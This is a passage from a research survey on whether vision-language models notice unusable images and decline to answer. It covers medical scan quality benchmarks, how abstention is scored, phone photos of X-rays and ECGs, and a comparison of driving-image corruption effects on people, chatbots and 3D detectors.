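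Whether an image is usable depends on the question. An X-ray that cuts off the bottom of the lungs can still show where the tip of a breathing tube lies, but it can't rule out a small effusion, because fluid collects at the bottom. A grainy CT scan may be good enough to find a large kidney stone but not a small liver tumor.

Kundu, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) built this dependence into a test in *Toward Vision Language Model-based Assessment of Clinical Quality and Usability*. They used MRI scans of the left atrium, a chamber of the heart. Doctors use these scans to plan ablation, which corrects an irregular heartbeat by destroying small areas of tissue. A radiologist scored each image for noise, motion and three aspects of how clearly it showed the anatomy. An image counted as usable only if its scores for motion, the edge of the atrium and the openings of the veins were all better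 than "poor". Noise alone didn't disqualify an image, because doctors can plan the treatment from a grainy image if the edges are clear.

In one study, four small VLMs were trained to write image quality reports, and GPT-4o-mini turned each report into a decision. The decisions matched the radiologist's on every test image with DeepSeek-VL-1.3B, and on 75% to 92% of test images with the other three models.

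These results are very preliminary. The dataset has 60 images from 20 patients, and the test used only 12 images, three from each of four patients. All three images from a patient have the same scores. The published statistics fit a test set of six usable and six unusable images, which would mean two patients of each kind. Kundu and colleagues derived the decision rule from the same radiologist's annotations, so the test can't show whether other radiologists would agree with it.

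### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

To handle a bad image safely, a model has to notice the defect without being asked about it and decline to answer because of it. Naming the defect when asked is easier and doesn't guarantee that the model will do either. In DriveBench, for example, some models could often identify a corruption when asked but still answered driving questions about the same images.

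*Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) used 60 questions from the Italian State Examination to compare how often a model recognizes an unusable image with how often it declines to answer. When a blank image replaced the medical one, the model pointed this out on 35 questions but abstained on only four to six. Answering was sometimes reasonable, because the questions also describe the patient, and that description can be enough for a diagnosis.

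A user couldn't have identified which answers were unsupported by challenging them. When told of a made-up consensus against its diagnosis, the model changed its answer in 94.4% of cases with the real image and 98.1% with the blank one. This kind of pressure also made the model give up its few abstentions.

### Detecting noise and artifacts

In May 2025, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DrVD-Bench*, asked 19 models 591 questions about image quality. They simulated noise at three strengths, equivalent to a typical error of about 5, 14 or 45 gray levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. The strongest noise is obvious to anyone. The table gives the accuracy of two leading models of the time and the average of all 19, calculated from the scores for each model:

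| Image | Defect | Questions | Random baseline | Average | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Noise | 100 | 45% | 81% | 99% | 94% |
| CT | Artifact | 100 | 51% | 55% | 64% | 65% |
| MRI | Noise | 100 | 42% | 73% | 94% | 84% |
| MRI | Artifact | 84 | 55% | 48% | 45% | 40% |
| X-ray | Noise | 100 | 46% | 64% | 88% | 69% |
| X-ray | Artifact | 61 | 51% | 65% | 70% | 74% |
| Ultrasound | Artifact | 46 | 53% | 44% | 50% | 46% |

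On CT and MRI, most models detected noise well but were close to chance on artifacts. This makes sense because noise looks much the same in any image, while recognizing a ghost or streak as false requires knowing what normal anatomy looks like. DrVD-Bench has no image-quality questions about pathology images.

The X-ray results seem to break the pattern, but the random baseline may be too low for them. Five models scored 70% on X-ray artifacts, but two of them, HealthGPT and RadFM, scored only 49% on X-ray noise, so they are unlikely to be good judges of image quality. If 43 of the 61 X-rays had the same correct answer, a model that always gave it would score 70%. On ultrasound, eight models scored exactly 50%, as would a model that always gave the same answer if half of the images had an artifact.

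In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025), which covers more than 40 kinds of degradation, 23 models also did worse than human experts, and several medical models did worse than general-purpose ones. The gap with experts was especially clear for mild defects and for fine comparisons between images. Missing a mild defect may do little harm, since mild corruption lowered most models' accuracy by only one or two points in MedQ-Deg.

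### Wrong body parts and flipped images

A sharp image can also be unusable because it shows the wrong thing. Before reading a scan, a radiologist checks that it shows the right body part, from the right angle and the right way up. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether models can make these checks, using sets of four or nine images. Some sets contained one image that didn't belong, such as an abdomen among chests, a flipped image or a side view among front views. In the others, all the images matched, and the model had to answer that nothing was wrong.

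The benchmark has 1,880 tasks, of which 705 use matching sets. These are the accuracies for six of the 17 models and a human expert. The last two columns cover sets with and without an odd picture:

| Model | Odd picture present | All pictures match | Orientation and type of scan | Body part and view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% | 59.0% | 62.1% |
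| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 66.8% | 43.8% | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.6% | 64.1% | 59.7% | 53.7% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 97% of the sets whose pictures all matched, so a hospital that used it to screen images would get false alarms for almost all the good ones. High scores on sets with an odd picture are therefore weak evidence that a model detected the problem. Some of those tasks give the odd picture's location and only require the model to identify what is wrong with it.

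The answer format also had a large effect on accuracy. MedGemma-1.5 gave the correct position of the odd picture 86.1% of the time when it answered in its own words, about the same as the expert (85.7%). When it chose the position from a list, its accuracy was 23.6%, compared with 82.1% for the expert. Three models scored exactly 50.0% on the yes-or-no questions, which suggests that they gave the same answer every time.

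Most models did worse with nine pictures than with four. Khan and colleagues conclude that the models don't compare all the pictures systematically. That may be right, but a random guess is also less likely to be correct with nine pictures than with four.

These tests are easier than the real task in that the prompt tells the model to look for a problem, which a doctor's question normally wouldn't. But they are also harder, because the model has to compare the image with other patients' images. A hospital would usually know which scan the doctor ordered, so the model could compare the image with the order instead.

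### Hiding the lesion

In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (September 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether MedGemma-4B would decline to diagnose a skin condition it couldn't see. They covered the main lesion in 200 photographs and asked the model to choose the most likely condition from a list. It gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. It also overused this diagnosis on uncovered photographs, giving it to nearly all patients with lupus.

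They then told the model to describe the lesion's location, type, shape, color and texture before choosing a diagnosis. Abstention rose from 12% to 72%. Neither prompt offered an option to abstain, so the model could do so only by departing from its instructions.

A prompt that makes a model decline more often is useful only if the model still answers questions about readable images. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the model declined on uncovered photographs, but they report that describing the image first raised its accuracy on all five of their datasets, for example from 46.2% to 62.3% on one and from 16.7% to 24.8% on Fitzpatrick17k.

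If refusals counted as errors, the model declined at most 38% of the photographs in the first of these datasets and at most 75% in Fitzpatrick17k. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't rule out a refusal rate on Fitzpatrick17k as high as the one for covered lesions. But at that rate, the model would have had to be right on about 88% of the photographs it answered, which is implausible given that its accuracy started at 16.7%. The prompt probably didn't cause mass refusals, though it may have caused some.

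### Offering a way to decline

Offering an "I don't know" option doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (October 2026), Hao and Floresca started with images that MedGemma had classified correctly and confidently. They added more and more noise or blur until each image was completely black, and let the model abstain at every step.

When given black images, MedGemma abstained on all 256 questions about retinal photographs, 15 of 128 radiology questions and none of the 346 questions about skin photographs. Its diagnosis for all 346 was actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch of skin. Across all the degraded skin photographs, it abstained in only 35 of 9,688 replies.

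Even the perfect result on retinal photographs evidently depended on where the abstention option appeared in the list. It had been last. When Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or the middle, the model's abstention rate on black retinal images fell from 100% to zero.

Ovis, like SmolVLM2 in the fog test, declined to answer even when the images were clear. It abstained on all 2,930 clean retinal photographs and 98.6% of the clean radiology questions.

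Khoramfar and colleagues included readable scans in their test of larger models. The models had to tell from a brain MRI scan whether a tumor had started in the brain (glioblastoma) or spread there from elsewhere (metastasis), or answer "UNSURE". The researchers then removed every slice that showed the tumor or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist who read 30 of the reduced scans answered "UNSURE" for all of them. The table shows how often the models did the same, on scans taken after an injection of contrast agent and on T2 scans, which highlight fluid:

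| Model | Contrast, complete | Contrast, tumor removed | T2, complete | T2, tumor removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% | 68.9% | 28.9% | 98.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% | 23.9% | 34.4% | 72.2% |

All four models abstained far more often when the tumor was missing, so they do respond to missing evidence. But on contrast scans, Gemini 2.5 Pro still named a tumor type for 59% of patients, and MedGemma did so for 76%.

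Khoramfar and colleagues also told GPT-5.4 more explicitly to answer "UNSURE" when the evidence was insufficient. On scans without the tumor, abstention rose from 73.3% to 80.0% with contrast and from 90.0% to 97.8% on T2. On complete scans, it stayed at 3.3% with contrast and rose only from 8.9% to 10.0% on T2. At least for this model, the more explicit prompt increased caution where it was needed and caused almost no extra abstention on complete scans.

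The remaining slices were still sharp, so this experiment tests missing evidence rather than poor image quality. GPT-5.4 is also well behind the strongest models of December 2026. The closest evidence for newer models comes from Gurram and colleagues, who found that all nine models they tested asked for a better image when shown a plain gray one. However, a gray rectangle is much easier to recognize as unusable than a scan with too much blur or motion.

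### How to score abstention

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model declines at the right times. Researchers instead use two numbers, which *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces to earlier work on prediction with a reject option:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 scans and gets 200 wrong. Its coverage is 100% and its risk is 20%. The hospital now lets it decline the worst 200 scans, which lowers coverage to 80%. The benefit depends on how many of the errors were on those scans:

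| Scans declined | Errors avoided | Errors among the other 800 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 200 with the worst image quality | 120 | 80 | 10% |
| The 200 it would get wrong | 200 | 0 | 0% |

If a model misreads 200 of 1,000 scans, and 120 of those errors are among the 200 worst scans, declining to read those 200 cuts its error rate on the rest from 20% to 10%. The model also gives up 80 answers that would have been right, and someone has to repeat or read all 200 scans. Declining scans at random would leave the error rate unchanged, so a high refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model is cautious.

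A risk-coverage curve extends this calculation to every possible cutoff. The tester sorts the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top 1%, 2% and so on, and plots the risk at each coverage. The area under the curve summarizes the results, and a smaller area is better. Areas from different studies may not be comparable because calculation methods differ. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, uses one that gives slightly larger areas than some others.

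A model that simply answers or declines gives only one point on the graph. Khoramfar and colleagues' results for complete T2 scans show why that can be a problem:

| Model | Patients answered, out of 90 | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81 | 24 | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 35 | 91% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 23 | 71% | 36% |

Gemini did better than Qwen on both measures. Qwen had a lower risk than GPT-5.4 but answered for 18 fewer patients, so these figures don't show which of the two is better at declining when it should. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends comparing methods at the same coverage. Here, that would mean counting the errors among the 64 GPT-5.4 answers with the highest confidence scores. GPT-5.4 should probably have declined more often in any case, because it chose correctly between two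 diagnoses for only 57% of the patients it answered for.

The tester also has to count errors differently for unusable images, because a lucky guess lowers the measured risk even when the image is black. Under noise, MedGemma stayed correct all the way to the black image on 29% of Hao and Floresca's radiology questions. Radiologists should therefore first mark which images can't support an answer, and the tester should count any diagnosis from those images as wrong. The tester also needs to report separately how often the model declines to answer questions about readable images.

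Counting refusals in free text also requires care. Lotfinia and colleagues looked for phrases such as "cannot see" and "unable to assess" in replies that didn't begin with a recognized answer. Under that rule, "I cannot see any fluid" counts as an abstention, although a doctor would read it as "no".

An average error rate can hide which patients' images a model declines. The sickest patients tend to have the poorest X-rays, so a model that declines the worst 20% of images could halve its error rate largely by excluding those patients. The tester should therefore report coverage for them separately.

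## What happens when a scan is photographed with a phone?

A patient who wants a chatbot's opinion on a scan may only have a phone photo of a printed film or a doctor's screen. Photographing a scan adds glare, stripes and tilt, and a photo of a CT or MRI scan may show only one slice out of hundreds. Networks built to read X-rays lose only a little accuracy on carefully taken photos. There is much less evidence about chatbots, because most researchers test them on exported images.

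### How many people ask chatbots about their scans?

In January 2026, Elon Musk reposted a video of himself telling people they could upload X-rays or MRI images to Grok, the chatbot from his company xAI, and "it will give you a medical diagnosis" (Fortune, 2026). The Deccan Herald has also described X users sending Grok their X-rays, MRIs and CT scans.

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, but many of these questions don't involve a scan. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organization, which found that 19% of people use chatbots to interpret lab results or medical tests. That figure includes blood tests. EMARKETER's *Consumers turn to ChatGPT for health advice, but trust remains nascent* describes a survey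 by the software vendor Tebra, in which 11% had uploaded prescription information, medical histories, or X-ray and skin images. The share who had uploaded an X-ray must be smaller, and neither survey counts phone photos separately.

### From the scanner to the chat window

Suppose a chest CT has 300 slices, each 1 mm thick. The scanner saves them in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images. Each slice has 512 by 512 pixels, and each pixel holds one of about 4,096 values in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The file also records how many millimetres a pixel covers, so a radiologist can measure a nodule. Each step on the way to a chatbot removes some of this:

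| Step | What remains | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor stops at one slice | 1 slice of 300 | Everything above and below it |
| The screen shows it in shades of gray | 256 levels | The original values, and all contrast outside the chosen range |
| The patient photographs the screen | A tilted picture with reflections | The true brightness, and detail under glare or stripes |
| The patient crops the photo | Part of the slice | The edges, the left/right marker and the scale |
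| A messaging app compresses it | A smaller file | Faint texture |
| The chat software shrinks it | Fewer pixels | The smallest nodules |

Choosing a single slice to photograph loses the most information. A nodule 6 mm across appears in about six slices of a 300-slice scan, so a slice chosen at random has about a 2% chance of showing it. Choosing a useful slice requires knowing where the abnormality is, which is often what the patient wants to find out.

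The second step depends on the doctor's settings. For lungs, the screen might spread its 256 grays over the range from −1,350 to 150, so one gray level covers about six Hounsfield units. For soft tissue, it might cover −160 to 240 and show everything below −160 as black. Healthy lung, at about −850, and a hazy patch of inflammation at −600 would then both look black. A doctor at the workstation can change the setting to see the patch, but nobody can recover it from the photo. Doctors who share pictures of scans have similar problems. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics*, a review, describes a study in which most participants missed a hip fracture on a smartphone, even though they could enlarge the image.

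Photographing a scan can also reduce its resolution. If the slice fills a quarter of the photo's width and the chat software shrinks the photo to 1,000 pixels across, the slice is 250 pixels wide. If the slice covers 350 mm of the body, a 6 mm nodule is then about four pixels wide, compared with nine in the original scan.

Exported images have usually been through the first two steps, so testing a chatbot on them leaves out only the damage from the later steps. Filming the screen with a phone while someone scrolls through the scan can avoid the first loss. In *Smartphone imaging repository*, measurements of bleeding in the head from such videos did not differ from those made on the hospital's system, and collecting and sending a video took about a minute. But people made those measurements, so a chatbot might not do as well with the videos.

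### Glare, stripes and tilt

Glare adds light to the picture, which reduces contrast most in dark areas. Suppose healthy lung on a screen has a brightness of 5 and an area of disease has 20, a ratio of 4 to 1. A reflection that adds 15 to both raises them to 20 and 35, so the ratio falls to 1.75 to 1 and the healthy lung looks as bright as the disease did before.

A phone photo of a scan on a screen can show stripes, called moiré, when the camera's grid of sensor pixels doesn't line up with the screen's grid. If neighboring screen pixels land 1.02 sensor pixels apart, the grids move out of alignment and back every 51 sensor pixels, which can produce a repeating band across the image of the chest.

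Tilt is easier to correct, because software can straighten the picture once it finds the four corners. Photographing a flat picture at an angle distorts it according to a formula with eight unknown numbers, and the corner positions supply the eight coordinates needed to calculate them. Straightening can't restore detail that the camera failed to record. *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data for Smartphone-captured Chest X-ray Photos* (2022) describes how to make training images for such software by placing X-rays on random backgrounds with a known distortion.

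### CheXphoto and the X-ray classifiers

Doctors in many countries already sent each other phone photos of X-rays for a second opinion, and much of the developing world still used film. Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) built the *CheXphoto* dataset to help classifiers work on such photos. They displayed 10,507 chest X-rays on a monitor and photographed them automatically with a Nokia phone on a tripod, changing the room, the lighting and the screen between batches. A physician photographed 1,000 of the same X-rays by hand with an iPhone. The dataset also has simulated glare, moiré and tilt, but only 200 photos of real film.

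Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXternal*, ran eight classifiers on the 668 photos in the test set, without any further training. Their main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correct positive and negative answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. These are the averages for the eight classifiers:

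| Finding | Original X-ray | Photo |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.643 | 0.580 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.621 | 0.571 |
| Partly collapsed lung | 0.587 | 0.574 |
| Fluid in the lung (edema) | 0.550 | 0.556 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.336 | 0.316 |
| Average | 0.570 | 0.534 |

All eight classifiers did significantly worse on photos, but the average loss was only about 6% of the original score. Three did significantly worse on the photos than radiologists did on the original X-rays.

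The classifiers ranked X-rays from least to most suspicious almost as well as before, with AUROC falling by 0.003 to 0.013, depending on the finding. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, 2020) found a similar drop for ten classifiers, from 0.924 to 0.916. MCC also depends on the cutoff for disease, so part of the loss in MCC may come from photos shifting the scores, as a new slide scanner can. If so, a new cutoff would recover some of the loss.

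These results probably don't apply to a snapshot taken by a patient. The physician kept the phone steady and centered the lungs, and the X-ray filled the screen against a black background. The classifiers were also among the best entries in a public competition. *CheXphotogenic* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that each classifier combined 8 to 32 models, which may have averaged out some errors.

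### More false alarms from printed film

The best evidence on photographed film comes from tuberculosis screening in Vietnam. In *Bridging the analog divide*, Codlin, Dao and colleagues (2026) printed 1,466 chest X-rays on film, photographed them with a Samsung phone, and ran the screening program Genki on the photos and the original files. AUROC was 0.94 for the files and 0.92 for the photos, a difference that was not statistically significant.

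Codlin and colleagues call the two comparable, but the photos would create a lot of extra work. The table uses cutoffs at which the program finds 53 of the 58 people with tuberculosis. The last column follows from the specificity and the number of people without the disease, 1,408:

| Image | Cutoff | Specificity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 0.20 | 89.3% | about 151 |
| Photo of film | 0.23 | 81.1% | about 266 |

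Finding the same 53 cases from photos would mean about 115 more false alarms, each of which could lead to an unnecessary laboratory test. A clinic that kept using the cutoff set for files would get at least that many extra false alarms, because photos raised the scores of people without tuberculosis. The specificity for photos is also barely above the 80% minimum in the screening standard the researchers used, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 79.0%.

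The photos were again better than most people would take, because the phone was on a tripod in a dark room, with the film on a light box and no stray light in the picture.

### Can software repair the photo?

Researchers have tried both training models on photos and repairing the photos. *Interpretation of smartphone-captured radiographs utilizing a deep learning-based approach* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier on CheXphoto. *Recovering medical images from CT film photos* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used 3D graphics software to create about 20,000 pictures of head CT films, and designed a network to correct the bending and uneven light. *CheXwhatsApp* (Antony, Porana and colleagues, 2025) addresses compression, with a dataset of 141,804 pairs of chest X-rays from before and after WhatsApp compressed them. It reports that the dataset made predictions up to 80% more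 stable, which doesn't necessarily mean more accurate.

A neural network can make a photo of a scan look very close to the original. In an example from *On-demand teleradiology using smartphone photographs as proxies for DICOM images* (2019), a photo of a screen had a structural similarity of 0.47 to the original, below the range for the most severe level in MedFM-Robust. The network raised it to 0.93. But a high structural similarity doesn't guarantee that the repair preserved a small nodule.

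*VisionCAD* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) tests whether restoring filmed X-rays also helps with diagnosis. A camera designed to be worn on the head films a radiologist's whole monitor from 50 to 60 cm away. Software finds the X-ray on the screen, and a network trained on pairs of original and filmed images restores it. A specialist classifier's average AUROC over 14 chest conditions was 0.799 on the original images, 0.728 on the filmed ones and 0.788 on the restored ones. Filming therefore removed about 24% of the classifier's advantage over chance, and restoration reduced that loss to about 4%.

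The loss before restoration is much larger than in the CheXphoto tests, perhaps because the camera's view is so wide. At that distance, a monitor 60 cm wide spans only about 1,400 of the 2,560 pixels across the camera's image, and the X-ray takes up only part of the monitor. The restoration network was trained on images from the same kind of camera, so it may work less well on photos from an ordinary phone.

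### Did the chatbots read the restored photos?

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write reports from the original and restored X-rays. This test comes closest to comparing photos with files for general-purpose VLMs, but it leaves out the unrestored photos that a patient would upload.

The models' reports scored nearly as well with restored images as with originals, but this may be because the prompt included a list of findings from the specialist classifier. Gemini's F1 score over ten findings was 41.4 with original images and 41.3 with restored ones, and GPT-4.1's was 35.6 and 34.2. Without the list, the scores on original images fell to 34.0 for Gemini and 26.8 for GPT-4.1. A model that copied the list would keep its score whatever the photo looked like, as long as the classifier still detected the findings. Asking for a report with the list and a blank image would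 show how much the images contributed.

The researchers also found no significant difference between original and restored images when they left out the list. This is better evidence, but a test based on only ten findings could easily miss a moderate loss.

### Cropped teeth and paper heart traces

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Two Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems Versus Dental Students*, published in October 2026, tested the effect of cropping alone, one of the things people do to their photos. ChatGPT and Gemini classified 50 cases from full and cropped dental X-rays. Cropping lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 68% to 50%. Gemini's rose from 72% to 82%, although that change could be due to chance. The two chatbots were four points apart on full images and 32 points apart on cropped ones, so a ranking based on full images would be a poor guide for someone who crops.

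Phone photos also matter for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical signal, because many hospitals print them on paper. Software can recover the signal from the paper, but *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* (2025) reports much worse results for phone photos than for good scans. The signal had about 5.4 times as much power as the error with good scans, but only 1.3 to 1.6 times as much with phone photos and scans of deteriorated paper. Stains and mold on some of the photographed paper may explain part of the difference.

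Chatbots have trouble with ECGs even without this damage. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 36 published ECG images and asked whether each showed a blocked heart artery. ChatGPT was right on 66.7% and Gemini on 55.6%, while a specialist network scored 86.1%. Always answering "yes" would also have scored 66.7%, because 24 of the 36 patients had a blockage. Unlike that constant answer, though, ChatGPT correctly cleared 11 of the 12 patients without one. Gemini's average confidence was 94% when it was right and 93% when it was wrong, so a user couldn't have relied on it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

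One specialist ECG system used a simple check for blurry photos. *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* describes 1,807 ECGs that researchers printed and photographed with phones. A program measured how sharply the brightness changed across each photo and labeled the photo too blurry to analyze if the result was below a cutoff. A check like this doesn't depend on the chatbot to detect the problem, but it wouldn't detect glare or a missing slice.

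### Which comparison is missing?

Recent scores on exported images don't show how well chatbots handle photos. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 88.7% of the CT questions correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 81.7%. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, seven older models got 17.3% of diagnoses right. The studies used different models and tasks, so neither provides a baseline for measuring how much accuracy drops when a scan is photographed with a phone.

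Without tests that compare a scan's original file with a phone photo of its film, nobody can tell patients how much more accurate a chatbot's answer would be if they requested the file. It is also unclear which chatbot handles photos best, whether glare or compression reduces accuracy more, and how often a chatbot would ask for a better picture.

The images for such a test already exist. CheXphoto pairs photos of X-rays with the originals, and *ECG-image-database* contains printed ECGs photographed with four phones, along with scans and the original signals. A tester could give a chatbot both versions of each image, and send the original twice to measure how often its answer changes even when the image is the same. For ECGs, the tester should also cover any diagnosis that the machine printed on the paper, because the chatbot could copy it from a photo in which the trace is unreadable.

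## How do specialist networks and people fare on the same images?

On DriveBench's corrupted images, people lost about 32 points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost about two. People started much higher and their answers depended on what they could see, so the smaller drop doesn't mean GPT-4o is more robust. In medicine, blurring mammograms hurt specialist networks' performance more than radiologists' for one kind of lesion. Poor images seem to have hurt family doctors' performance more than a Google chatbot's.

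To compare multimodal models, specialist networks and people fairly, a tester should give each the same degraded images, ask the same question and score the answers in the same way. The tester should also report the score on clean images beside each drop, although even a high clean score doesn't prove that a model uses the images, since a text-only model outscored radiologists on chest X-ray questions. Most published comparisons fail to meet at least one of these conditions. MVDriveBench, for example, tested people only with all six cameras.

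### People on DriveBench's images

Xie and colleagues tested people to check that DriveBench's corruptions make the images harder to read. According to their supplement, they sampled 15 of the 200 keyframes and asked only the multiple-choice questions about perception and behavior. For questions about one camera, people saw only that camera's image, as the models did. The researchers also sampled so that the same keyframe was less likely to appear under two corruptions, because someone who had seen a scene in snow might remember it in fog.

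These are some of the accuracies on the perception questions. The averages over the corruptions are calculated from the detailed results:

| Images | People | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.3% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Snow | 80.0% | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Darkness | 53.3% | 63.5% | 60.0% |
| Reduced color palette | 46.7% | 54.0% | 58.5% |
| Zoom blur | 40.0% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| Fog | 33.3% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
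| Average of 15 corruptions | 60.9% | 56.7% | 55.7% |

The supplement doesn't give the number of participants. Every human accuracy is a multiple of one fifteenth, which is consistent with 15 questions per condition, each answered once. The score on clean images would then be 14 out of 15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to nearly 100%. People's accuracy very probably fell, but the drop could be much smaller or larger than 32 points. The results for single corruptions are even less precise, and they aren't good evidence that a reduced color palette is harder for people than snow.

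The trial also fails the first requirement for a fair comparison, because the models answered all 200 questions while people answered only a sample of 15 per condition. The models could easily have been scored on the same sample. Xie and colleagues had also removed scenes that were too hard for people, which probably raised people's score on clean images.

On the 100-point scale of DriveBench's judge, people's perception score fell from 47.67 on clean images to 38.32 on corrupted ones, and their behavior score fell from 69.51 to 54.09, while most models' scores barely changed. Some of these figures differ from the supplement, where people's perception scores average 32.4 across the 15 corruptions and their behavior score on clean images is 65.00. The main paper gives 69.5% as people's accuracy on the behavior questions, so the 69.51 in its table of scores may be an accuracy copied there by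 mistake.

The judge's scores are a poor basis for comparing people with models, because people lost points for not writing explanations and the models' perception scores include open-ended questions that people didn't answer.

### Why a drop can be a good sign

In fog, people got five of 15 questions (33%) right, while GPT-4o got 61% right. But GPT-4o also got 59.5% right without an image, so its higher score is not evidence that it detected anything in the fog that people missed.

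Always answering "Going ahead" scores 50% on the full set of questions, and people would probably have done better in fog by doing that. They evidently tried to read the images and sometimes misread them. People scored 43 points above this baseline on uncorrupted images and about 11 points above it under corruption, while GPT-4o scored only nine points above it on uncorrupted images.

Testing people on blank images would make this comparison more reliable. With a black image, some people might guess from the coordinates, as the models seem to do, and others might pick an option at random. The trial also didn't let people decline to answer, as a careful driver would have wanted to do in the thickest fog.

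### Detectors under the same kinds of corruption

Cars that don't use language models rely on specialist networks, such as 3D object detectors. A camera-based detector takes the six images and places a box around each vehicle and pedestrian, with its position, size, direction and speed. Many detectors first combine the images into a map of the scene from above, called a bird's-eye view.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, extended the earlier *RoboBEV* benchmark from 26 to 33 networks, most of them detectors. They applied eight corruptions at three severities to nuScenes images. The usual measure is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS):

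NDS = (5·mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, error))) / 10

Here mAP, the mean average precision, measures how well the detector finds objects. The sum covers five errors in the boxes it places correctly: position, size, direction, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The benchmark then calculates how much of the clean score each detector keeps, which it calls the resilience rate:

resilience rate = average NDS under corruption / clean NDS

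In the table, NDS is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the corrupted scores are calculated from the other two columns:

| Detector | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse4D | 54.4 | 29.9 | 55.0% |
| SOLOFusion | 53.8 | 34.7 | 64.5% |
| BEVFormer | 51.7 | 31.3 | 60.4% |
| DETR3D | 42.2 | 29.9 | 70.8% |
| BEVDet (tiny) | 40.4 | 18.7 | 46.3% |

DETR3D and Sparse4D score the same on corrupted images. Sparse4D keeps a much smaller share of its clean-image score only because that score is higher, so its larger drop is no reason to prefer DETR3D. The detector that keeps the largest share, 76.9%, scored only 26.2 on clean images and about 20 on corrupted ones.

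The most accurate version of SOLOFusion did best under corruption, and Xie and colleagues attribute this to its use of many earlier frames. They also found that detectors that don't explicitly estimate depth tend to be more robust. Darkness can ruin depth estimates, and BEVDet (tiny), which relies on them, kept only 12% of its score in the dark.

The benchmark also includes networks that combine cameras with LiDAR. One of them, BEVFusion, scored 71.4 with clean images, 67.9 with darkened ones, and 68.0 with the camera images blacked out completely, so the darkened images were no better than none. Its score stayed steady because of the LiDAR, much as some VLMs' scores stay steady because of the text.

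With snow added to the images by software, BEVFormer kept about a third of its score, while people answered 12 of 15 DriveBench questions correctly. The images, tasks and scores all differ, so these results don't show that people cope better with snow. BEVFormer had to find every object in six views, which is much harder than choosing one of three directions for a single object, as people did.

### A VLM that picks the repair tool

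DriveBench's researchers also tried using a VLM to help the detectors. Their method, Robust Agentic Utilization (RAU), has three steps:

1. InternVL2 looks at the image and names the corruption.
2. Software picks the repair network trained for that corruption.
3. The detector runs on the repaired image.

This requires a separate repair network for each corruption. Xie and colleagues trained six of them, each on 600 images, and tested the method with two detectors. The VLM doesn't have to run on every frame, because the weather changes slowly. These are the NDS results:

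| Images | BEVFormer | BEVFormer, repaired | DETR3D | DETR3D, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.7 | – | 43.4 | – |
| Snow | 16.9 | 41.3 | 17.2 | 39.4 |
| Motion blur | 22.9 | 28.4 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| Darkness | 25.3 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Brightness | 41.7 | 42.8 | 41.8 | 41.1 |
| Fog | 40.6 | 41.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 |
| Reduced color palette | 36.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 28.8 |
| Average of six corruptions | 30.64 | 35.44 | 30.76 | 34.12 |

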